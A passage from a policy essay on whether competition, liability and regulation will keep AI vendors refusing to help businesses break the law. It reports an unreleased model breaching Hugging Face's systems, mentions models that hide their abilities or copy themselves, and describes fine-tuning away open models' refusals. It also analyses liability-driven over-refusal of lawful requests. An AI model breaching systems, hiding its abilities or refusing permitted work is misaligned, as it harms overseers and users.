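Some people already consider such rules pointless. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by thezvi, includes Michael Roe's argument that open models had largely overtaken the *Model Spec* because "We all have models that will tell us whatever we ask for." Thezvi disagrees, and adds that even if open models caught up, a vendor would still want a model that performs well, that businesses can safely build on, and that doesn't cause harm.

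The second reason is commercial. A shop that puts an AI assistant on its website doesn't want it to give customers tips on shoplifting, even if they could easily find those tips elsewhere. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals for the *Model Spec*. A rule can therefore be worth keeping even when it no longer stops anyone from getting the information.

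xAI has gone furthest in the other direction with its Grok models, though its written terms still forbid illegal use. It markets fewer restrictions in general, and a customer who wanted a plan for illegal discharge would have to find out by asking whether that included crime.

OpenAI may have been influenced by Grok when it adopted the language of intellectual freedom, since Grok had been available for more than a year by then. If so, OpenAI copied the language more than the behaviour. In the *Blind Refusal* study, the GPT-5.4 models were far less willing than Grok-4 to help people get round bad rules.

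### Professional advice and rival models

Vendors have also copied each other's restrictions. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice, and some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that little had changed, since ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. It described the new wording as part of an effort to protect OpenAI from liability. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that the policy resembled one Anthropic had announced that August, with the same emphasis on human oversight.

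The version now in force covers anyone "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. A manufacturer that asks ChatGPT about its own waste isn't offering advice to anyone, so the rule doesn't cover it. A start-up selling advice on environmental law to hundreds of manufacturers would need to involve a lawyer, who would be bound by professional rules against assisting crime.

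Competition can also make a vendor stricter when a restriction hinders its rivals. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer limits on using its models to train substitutes, and a new requirement that services get OpenAI's approval to resell access to its models. OpenAI justifies the training limits by the risk that a copy would lack its safeguards, but the limits protect its business whether or not the copy is dangerous.

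None of these changes removed the ban on using OpenAI's services for illicit activities. OpenAI says it revises its policies partly to make sure they are "not overly restrictive", so it has had a reason and several opportunities to narrow that ban.

### Promises about dangerous models

OpenAI has been more open about competition in its wider safety commitments, which cover how it tests and protects models that could cause severe harm. These commitments appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which deals with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A revision in April 2025 added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it promises to do four things first:

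- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause rests on the idea that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could decide that most people it refuses will now use the rival's model, and lower its own figure to 60%. OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, but the less careful developer would in effect have set the standard for both.

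The same logic applies even more easily to unlawful business advice. If an altered open-weights model will write a discharge plan, a vendor could argue that writing one itself does no additional harm. OpenAI has not extended the clause to such advice, and the *Model Spec* has no similar exception. The argument assumes that the alternative is equally good and that people will switch to it. Both assumptions are doubtful for a manufacturer with a complicated plan.

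Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would also stop specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, even though recent ones had already reached its "medium" level of risk. The revision added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI's first explanation for the update was unrelated to competition: protecting stronger models would require more planning and coordination.

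OpenAI's commitments have since become stricter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its safety practices fitted new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August it strengthened its safeguards after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the urgency to the breach, the Astra tests and rapid progress in the company's own research.

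In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticising the company cited this decision in November. Such a promise is especially vulnerable to competition, because a vendor that keeps it must stop development while its rivals continue. A vendor that refuses to write a discharge plan gives up far less, because it loses at most the clients who wanted one.

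Anthropic dropped its pause commitments, but this didn't change what Claude may tell a manufacturer about its waste. Anthropic also kept the bans that the Pentagon wanted it to drop.

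## Whether liability can make vendors keep the restriction

Vendors can delete their own bans. If courts made vendors pay for crimes planned with their models, vendors would have a much stronger reason to keep those bans. Liability would also apply to every large vendor, so a vendor that kept its ban would have less to fear from its rivals.

The effect of liability would depend on when it was introduced. In the worked example, the restriction was worth keeping if it saved a vendor at least $0.4m a year in liability when permissive rivals were few, or $2.2m when they were common. An expected liability of $1m a year for permissive advice would therefore stop vendors from dropping the restriction while few rivals had done so. It would not bring the restriction back once most vendors had dropped it, because a vendor that tightened its rules alone would lose more than it saved in liability.

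### Whether an AI vendor can act as a gatekeeper

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines gatekeeper liability, which holds professionals such as accountants and lawyers liable for others' misconduct that they could have prevented. This works only if the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct and the wrongdoer needs the gatekeeper's service and can't get it from someone else.

Vendors of hosted models can detect some wrongs easily, since every request passes through their systems. A plant manager who asks how to hide a discharge from inspectors reveals his purpose, but if he asks only how often inspectors visit, the vendor can't tell whether he wants to hide a discharge or prepare for a visit. The vendor also rarely learns whether a discharge took place.

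The manufacturer needs the service less than a public company needs an audit. Illegal discharge saves it money even without a plan, so a vendor that refuses to write one makes the crime less profitable but doesn't prevent it.

Substitutes are the biggest problem, and even respected professionals can substitute for one another. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes an internal email from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The email seems to show that after the firm refused a client an opinion letter on a tax scheme, an outside lawyer steered the client to its competitor KPMG. Liability could stop one large AI vendor from taking clients that another has refused, but it would do much less to stop a client from running an altered open-weights model on its own server.

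### KPMG's calculation

A vendor that counts only money will keep a restriction if

*k* × *F* > *G*

where *k* is the chance that it has to pay for permissive advice, *F* is the amount it would pay and *G* is the extra profit from giving the advice. If the authorities catch one vendor in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the profit.

KPMG did a calculation of this kind in 1998, when it was about to sell a tax shelter called OPIS. The shelter produced large paper losses that rich clients could set against their real income. American law required the organisers of tax shelters to register them with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In a memo to a senior colleague, *OPIS Tax Shelter Registration*, Ritchie (1998) assumed that OPIS met the legal definition of a tax shelter and recommended not registering it anyway.

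According to figures reprinted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an average deal would earn KPMG $360,000 in fees, and the maximum penalty for failing to register it was $31,000. KPMG might pay only half of that, because its partner in the scheme, Presidio, also had a duty to register. Even if the IRS had caught every deal, the full penalty would have deterred KPMG only if its costs exceeded 91% of the fee.

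The penalty was so small partly because Congress had based it on the amount invested in the shelter rather than the size of the tax deduction. According to a second memo, attached to Ritchie's, the penalty was $500 or 1% of the amount invested, whichever was greater. KPMG's fees, however, were a percentage of the tax loss the client wanted.

Ritchie also thought the chance of a penalty was low. The IRS had apparently chosen not to enforce the registration rule, and it could waive the penalty for a firm with reasonable cause. As far as Ritchie knew, none of KPMG's competitors registered the products they sold to individuals. He wrote that if KPMG did so, it would suffer a "severe competitive disadvantage" and be unable to compete in that market. People who expect competition to remove AI restrictions attribute the same reasoning to AI vendors.

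Lawrence DeLap, who oversaw professional standards in KPMG's tax practice, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had advised registering OPIS. The head of the practice overruled him. KPMG then sold OPIS to 111 people in 79 transactions and reported about $28m in fees, or about $354,000 a transaction, very close to Ritchie's forecast. Penalties of $31,000 for each of the 79 transactions would have come to $2.4m.

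A harsher penalty, not yet in force, already existed for confidential shelters sold to companies. It was 50% of the promoters' fees, or 75% if they had intentionally failed to register. At the higher rate, the penalty on a $360,000 fee would be $270,000. That might wipe out the profit on a deal if the IRS were certain to find it, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected cost would be only $27,000. Lawmakers trying to deter AI vendors would have the same difficulty with any fine set as a fraction of revenue, since regulators will never see most of the conversations.

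### What the 2005 settlement changed

KPMG's penalty was far larger than Ritchie had estimated. In August 2005 the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing over OPIS and three other shelters and agreed to pay $456m, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005).

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil fines for failing to register the shelters | $100m |
| Criminal fines equal to the fees KPMG had earned | $128m |
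| Restitution for taxes the IRS lost because KPMG withheld documents until time limits expired | $228m |

The total was about 3.6 times the fees. If the fees had been pure profit, a firm that foresaw this penalty would still have sold the shelters unless it thought the chance of paying was above 28%. The IRS alleged that KPMG's leaders went ahead even though the firm's own tax experts and others had warned them that doing so could lead to a criminal investigation. Ritchie's memo covered only the penalties for not registering. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by budgeting for a modest fine and ignoring the possibility of prosecution.

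The settlement also removed much of the opportunity for profit. KPMG had to close two practice areas, including the one that advised wealthy individuals, and stop selling pre-packaged tax products. It also accepted limits on fees not based on hourly rates and three years of outside monitoring. The same day, prosecutors announced charges against nine people, including KPMG's former deputy chairman. Such charges may deter executives more than a fine shared with the firm's other partners.

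But KPMG's penalty came seven years after the memo, and the government used an agreement to avoid convicting the firm. The Attorney General said this would protect innocent workers from the consequences of a conviction. Prosecutors dropped the charge once KPMG had complied, while 16 former partners still faced trial (*U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*, Los Angeles Times). Prosecutors would probably be at least as reluctant to destroy an AI vendor that thousands of businesses rely on every day.

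KPMG's case is also easier for prosecutors than most cases over AI advice would be. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations saw a "bright line difference" between answering one client's tax question and developing a generic shelter to market to many. An AI adviser falls between the two, because it answers one client's question but could give thousands of others much the same answer. A vendor would look a lot like KPMG if it advertised a tool for planning illegal discharges, but not if it sold a general-purpose model that sometimes wrote such a plan on request.

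### Helping and knowing

Someone harmed by a crime can sometimes sue those who helped the criminal. An important ruling on such suits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The family argued that the companies had let ISIS post material, had recommended it to users through their algorithms, and had profited from advertising while doing too little to remove the material.

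The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrong. The defendant must knowingly give substantial help, and courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a defendant that helped only a little must have known a lot. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user and had mostly failed to act. The Court reasoned that holding them liable would expose any communications company to liability if it knew wrongdoers were using its service and didn't stop them.

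An AI vendor whose model writes a discharge plan has done more than the platforms did.

| | The platforms in *Taamneh* | A vendor whose model writes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the material | Users | The vendor's own model |
| Fit to the wrongdoer | The same service for everyone | A plan for one particular factory |
| Link to the wrong | No claim that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms | The factory follows the plan |
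| What the company knew | ISIS was using its service | Some customers want unlawful plans, but no employee read this request |

The last row describes the vendor's best defence. The vendor's model may have inferred that the manufacturer was planning a crime, but *Taamneh* doesn't settle whether a company consciously takes part in a crime when only its software has processed the plan. The ruling interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, but it is likely to influence other cases because the Court based its reading on the general law of aiding and abetting.

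If courts follow this approach, they will treat naming an unlawful option very differently from helping with it. A model that mentions the river, or states the size of the fine, gives so little help that a claimant would need strong evidence of the vendor's knowledge. A full plan that includes false inspection records is substantial help. The claimant must also show that somebody committed the wrong, so the vendor is not liable if a manufacturer reads the plan and then pays for treatment. Such liability would therefore support the narrower norm, under which advisers describe crimes but refuse to assist, better than it would support a ban on mentioning them.

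The Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), Sony and other copyright holders had sued Cox, an internet provider, for not doing enough about customers who downloaded works illegally. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended that infringement. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* sees possible implications for generative AI services.

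The Cox ruling doesn't apply to pollution or tax fraud. But if courts reasoned the same way about unlawful advice, a general-purpose vendor that quietly relaxed its rules would be fairly safe from liability, even if it knew that some clients would use the advice to break the law, while a company that sold an altered model as a tool for crime would not. Liability would then discourage vendors from advertising looser rules more than from adopting them. That would still affect competition somewhat, because clients would find it harder to choose an unrestricted adviser if none could describe itself as one.

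### Advice to a cartel

European competition law may be stricter about what a vendor ought to know. Suppose the manufacturer asks its AI adviser to draft a secret agreement with two rivals to raise prices. EU law can punish a company that knowingly helps a cartel even if it doesn't compete in the cartel's market. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) argues that an AI provider could be liable if it knew, or should reasonably have known, that customers were using its system in this way. The law firm suggests four signs of awareness:

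- The provider markets the tool for anti-competitive use, for example as a way for traders to achieve a large price rise across a market.
- It licenses the tool to several competitors so that they can coordinate in secret.
- It receives complaints about such use and does nothing.
- Its internal documents show that it knew of the risk and failed to take appropriate steps.

As in the Cox case, a vendor's marketing can be used against it. Complaints and internal documents would give a European authority more evidence, since they can show that a vendor ignored a problem it never advertised. But a vendor that tests whether its model will help run a cartel, and finds that it does, has produced evidence against itself unless it fixes the model. A responsible vendor would fix it, but a less responsible one might not run the test.

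DLA Piper also advises providers to exclude anti-competitive conduct from their acceptable use policies. The EU AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document these policies, but a vendor generally can't escape this liability through its contract with the user. It is unsettled whether the vendor has a positive duty to filter such requests. The firm is extending older cases about companies that helped cartels, and it cites no ruling against an AI provider.

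### Defective software in Europe

Liability can apply regardless of what a vendor knew. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to its introduction, software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

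Several of its rules would worry a vendor. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, a court must presume whichever point the victim can't prove, as long as the victim shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption, but it can't exclude its liability by contract. It also can't reduce what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If people downstream fell ill after the manufacturer followed a model's discharge plan, the vendor could not pay them less by blaming the manufacturer.

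Those people would first have to show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The vendor could reply that the model did what its user asked. It could also cite the statement in the directive's introduction that information is not a product. A discharge plan is information, but a model that readily writes one might be defective software, and it is unclear from the directive which description would prevail.

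The directive also covers only a few kinds of harm. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Price-fixing, tax fraud and breach of contract mostly cause financial losses, so their victims would have no claim under the directive. A manufacturer that paid an $8m penalty after taking bad advice would have no claim either. The directive therefore gives vendors little reason to withhold most of the unlawful options a business might consider.

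### What happens to open models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Giving software away isn't enough to qualify, because the European Union treats free supply as commercial if it is part of a business. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. Amazon, which publishes the weights of its Ergo model and also charges customers to use it, would probably struggle to claim the exemption, while a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free could probably claim it.

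Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A business that removed a model's refusals and sold access to the modified model would therefore take on liability for it. The original developer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the model, unless the change was within its control.

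Liability may be most effective against sellers of altered models. They have customers and bank accounts, and their advertisements could show that they meant the product for unlawful use. Shutting them down would make unrestricted advisers less convenient, especially for small firms that can't run a large model themselves.

An anonymous person who posts altered weights is much harder to hold liable. A claimant would have to identify them and find a court with jurisdiction over them, and the person would need enough money to pay damages. Even if the claimant won, copies of the model would keep working. In the deterrence condition, *k* is close to zero for such a person, so a larger penalty hardly helps. They also may not be motivated by profit.

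### Why liability could cause over-refusal

Vendors that fear lawsuits will also refuse many lawful requests, because a vendor earns only a small part of what a good answer is worth. Suppose 10,000 people ask how waste inspections work. Each answer is worth $20 to a lawful user and earns the vendor $1. One person uses the answer to commit a crime that does $50,000 of harm, and a court makes the vendor pay for the harm. Answering everyone gives lawful users about $200,000 of benefit, four times the harm. But the vendor earns $10,000 and pays $50,000, so it refuses all 10,000 requests.

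Alzola (2017), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, argues that holding gatekeepers such as auditors liable can be unfair and can have bad results, partly because liability affects which clients they accept. Alzola quotes a member of America's audit regulator who reported that some small public companies were finding it harder to hire one of the four largest audit firms. AI vendors might similarly offer their franker advisers only to big companies with legal departments, and give small firms a version that refuses to discuss any option that could lead to a fine.

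Gatekeepers may also put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs (Tuch, 2017, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*). KPMG staff discussed creating a separate entity to register tax shelters so that the firm's name would not appear on the forms. An AI vendor could similarly license a permissive model to a small company with few assets, which would face the lawsuits while the vendor collected licensing fees.

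Lawmakers could reduce both problems by rewarding vendors for good refusals as well as punishing them for bad answers. According to Alzola, Kraakman preferred punishment because nobody can verify the wrongs a gatekeeper prevents, but rewards such as legal immunity can work when a gatekeeper's contribution is easy to observe. An AI model's refusals are unusually easy to observe, since a tester can send competing models the same thousand questions. A legislature could protect vendors from liability if their models refuse to write criminal plans but still answer lawful questions about fines and inspections.

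Without some protection of that kind, strict liability could increase the demand for unrestricted advisers, which it was meant to limit. A small manufacturer with an honest question about inspections might get no answer from any large vendor and install an altered model instead. It would then have an adviser that presents unlawful options the next time it had to pay for treatment.

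## Whether regulation can set a floor for every vendor

Anyone who sues an AI vendor has to show harm, and usually needs some proof that the vendor knew what its client was doing. A regulator needs neither, so it could order every vendor to withhold plans for illegal discharges, then test the models and fine any vendor whose model wrote one, even if nobody had yet polluted a river.

### The case for a common rule

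If regulation bars every vendor from writing a discharge plan, a vendor that refuses to write one won't lose the manufacturer's business to another vendor. In the hypothetical market where three vendors dropped the norm one after another, none ended up with an advantage over the others, and together they faced an extra $3.1m of liability a year. A law that stopped the first vendor from dropping the norm would have left all three better off, unless many clients stopped using vendors altogether.

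A common rule would also ease the price pressure on principals that Shleifer described. If the manufacturer's rival can't buy a plan either, polluting saves it $1.4m a year rather than $2.2m, so it has less room to undercut competitors.

The more vendors obey the rule, the more a vendor can earn by breaking it. Suppose there are three vendors with 1,000 clients each, and 15% of the other two's clients would move to the only vendor that broke the rule. It would gain 300 clients, worth $6m a year at $20,000 each. If the regulator had a one-in-five chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $30m for each year of cheating to make cheating unprofitable on average. The regulator could improve its chances by sending test questions, though a vendor could keep its public model strict and sell a looser one to customers it trusted.

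### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious candidate for a common rule, since it applies to companies that supply AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere. It takes effect in stages, and amendments changed the timetable in July 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
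|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| The most capable of these models | Also testing, reduction of large-scale risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | No social scoring, harmful manipulation or certain other uses | Applies; two new bans since 2 December |
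| High-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit checks | Detailed requirements for each system | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

None of this requires an adviser to withhold unlawful options in general. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. A plan to hack a competitor might fall within that list, but tax fraud, price-fixing and a single factory's illegal discharge of waste water almost certainly don't. The Act also lets developers decide what their acceptable use policies forbid.

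Even the modest duties have taken effort to enforce. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the law binds them even if they don't sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta signed none of it.

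### Why a fine-tuned variant falls below the line

Open-weights models can qualify for lighter duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers who release a model under a genuinely free licence, without charging for it, don't have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for businesses that build on it. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The strongest open models probably exceed that figure.

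Someone who alters a model is a different matter. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common rule of thumb shows how far below that line an ordinary variant falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 8 billion parameters, about the most common size among the less restricted variants, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for counting as a provider is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who trains away the model's refusals with 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and would need 500,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold.

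The guidelines also contain fallback thresholds, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). For most models the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 70,000 times what the hobbyist used. The Commission deliberately set it high so that businesses could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

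Lowering the threshold would achieve little, because a modifier who crosses it mostly has to document the change and the new training data. The hobbyist could comply by accurately describing how he removed the refusals. The full duties to assess and reduce risk would apply only to someone whose changes to a systemic-risk model crossed the threshold.

### The one floor on what models produce

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban two kinds of output from 2 December 2026: realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. These bans are the closest the Act comes to a common rule on what AI must refuse.

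A vendor breaks the new rule if it supplies a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people could foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from its system without significant technical changes. The regulation lists refusal training as a possible safeguard. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a vendor relying on its contract terms alone would struggle to show it had done enough. The written ban that failed to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of minors would probably be no defence under the new rule. Fines can reach €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

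A legislature could easily copy this test's wording to cover plans for illegal discharge, but the test would suit them less well. A regulator can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, and the image can cause harm without anyone taking further action. A description of how inspectors sample a river could come from a polluter's plan or from a training course for inspectors, and it harms no one until somebody acts on it. The EU also had to define only two categories, whereas a rule against helping with anything unlawful would cover every offence in 27 countries, including some that most people consider trivial.

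### Rules on professional advice

New York legislators have treated AI advice as a licensing question. Senate Bill S7263 would make the owner or operator of a chatbot pay for damage it causes while doing a licensed professional's work. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill's sponsor compares such a chatbot to a person who gives harmful medical advice while pretending to be a doctor.

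New York's bill would have done more than stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. According to the law firm Dechert, it would also have stopped them from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only licensed people may give, in fields including law, medicine and engineering. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins.

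On that wording, a chatbot that explained the $8m penalty to the manufacturer might be practising law, and one that designed a cheaper treatment system might be practising engineering. The bill could therefore have suppressed the lawful option as readily as the unlawful one. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* describes the supporters' stated aim as ensuring that only licensed humans give professional advice. A licensed lawyer may tell a client what happens to firms that break the law, so the bill would change who gives this information, but clients who can pay could still get it just as easily.

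The bill is not law. Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, and it reached its third reading in March 2026. Senators amended it in May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance creates no new duties, but the consumer law it explains is in force and carries fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

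The guidance covers how businesses treat consumers. The manufacturer would be liable if its sales agent misled shoppers about a price, but its private questions about waste aren't covered. This puts pressure on vendors through their customers but doesn't set a legal floor for them. A business that is liable for its agent's lies has good reason to buy an agent that doesn't lie, which supports the view that many principals will pay for restraint.

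### Building AI to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* argues more generally that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should have to design those agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. The duties would draw on central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines the proposal, traces it to agency law. Agency law assumes that human agents must themselves obey the law, which stops a principal from profiting by having someone else do the harm. An AI agent has no such obligation unless the law creates one.

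Under the proposal, legislators could impose duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, and a user might be liable for knowingly using one that doesn't. Regulators could also test agents before deployment. The proposal supports such testing most strongly for agents that do government work, and leaves open what to require of private companies.

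The rule would probably not stop an adviser from describing unlawful options. The article concentrates on systems that act, on the ground that they can harm more interests than systems that only produce text. Many AI advisers now do both, so the rule might apply to a system when it files a false inspection report but not when it describes discharging waste into the river. An act is covered roughly when a human who did the same thing would break the law. A human consultant who mentions that some factories discharge waste illegally, and states the penalty, commits no crime, but one who writes the plan and forges the records probably does. An AI designed to obey the law would therefore behave much as the third view recommends, describing crimes but refusing to help with them.

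The law is harder to apply when an AI adviser recommends a crime, because a human adviser's guilt often depends on what he knew and intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts like knowledge and intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI. It also warns that conduct that is harmless when a human does it may do damage when an AI system does it at great speed or scale. For example, an AI adviser that estimated every factory's odds of an inspection could weaken enforcement without breaking any law written for human consultants.

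A milder idea in *Law-Following AI* is to make developers publish which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. A legal department could then tell a restrained adviser from a lax one without testing both, but a plant manager who wanted the lax one could use the same information to find it.

The proposal has not become law. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still describe law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

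### What happened to sellers of tax avoidance

Since 2004, Britain has required promoters of many tax avoidance schemes to disclose them to the tax authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), soon after putting them on sale. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which clients must report back. The rule doesn't forbid the advice, though the state would rather nobody bought it, but the disclosures help HMRC see which tax returns to examine and ministers see which loopholes to close.

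Parliament later made users of many schemes pay the disputed tax upfront, and allowed HMRC to name promoters and order them to stop selling a scheme. Since 2024, ignoring such an order has been a crime.

The market shrank. HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to schemes marketed to individuals fell from well over £1bn a year in the mid-2000s to roughly half a billion by the early 2020s. The big accountancy firms largely withdrew, leaving perhaps a few dozen promoters. Most of those sell schemes that disguise wages as loans, often to contractors and agency workers who may not understand what they are joining. Some operate from abroad, and some close one company and open another when HMRC catches up with them. The figures are rough, and they come from HMRC, which is measuring its own work. Disclosure also overlapped with so many other measures that nobody can say how much it achieved by itself.

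If AI followed the same course, the large vendors would obey a common rule, and small, disreputable sellers would serve the clients who still wanted unlawful options. That would be an achievement, since a manufacturer that distrusts such sellers might give up on breaking the law. But an environmental regulator would lack one of HMRC's advantages. HMRC can look for users as well as sellers, because a tax scheme works only if the client files a tax return. A manufacturer with an unlawful discharge plan doesn't have to send anyone a form that reveals it.

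### Foreign vendors and private models

Like the remaining promoters, AI vendors can operate from abroad. The AI Act partly addresses this. If a foreign developer excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company becomes the provider. This rule doesn't help when a manufacturer opens an account on a foreign website, but regulators can still make such websites harder to find. On the first day of the new EU bans, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta whether people could reach "nudification" apps through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

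A downloaded model is harder to regulate, because the manufacturer needs no seller once it has the file. *Law-Following AI* considers a ban on possessing or using unrestricted advisers, which could increase the manufacturer's legal risk. In the earlier example, the manufacturer gained $0.2m a year by switching entirely to an unrestricted adviser. A 5% yearly chance of a $5m fine for possession would cost it $0.25m a year on average, making the switch unprofitable. But if it used the model only for this one question, it would still be about $0.35m ahead.

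Detecting private use would take much more intrusive methods. *Law-Following AI* mentions computer chips that would run only agents certified as law-following. It also notes that strict limits on who may possess powerful AI could create dangers of their own. Such chips would also inconvenience many people who have no intention of breaking the law.

### Free speech

A ban on information also has to hold up in court. EU lawmakers accepted that their ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression. They defended it as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and requires only reasonable safeguards from vendors whose systems have other purposes. A rule against naming unlawful options would be much harder to defend as closely tailored, because it would also cover the contents of any textbook on environmental law.

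American courts would probably be stricter still about a ban on naming or describing crimes, though they allow some liability for instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, and few AI vendors would concede that. Courts have also not settled how far the Constitution protects text that a model writes. A law against supplying tailored discharge plans to people who have announced their purpose would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but one that also banned telling them the size of the fine would have very little chance of surviving on that point.

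## Whether procurement rules protect or remove restrictions

A government that would struggle to defend in court a ban on describing crimes can still choose what it buys. Procurement rules, the terms on which a large organisation buys, bind only the vendors that want its business, but one such contract may be worth more to a vendor than dozens of ordinary clients.

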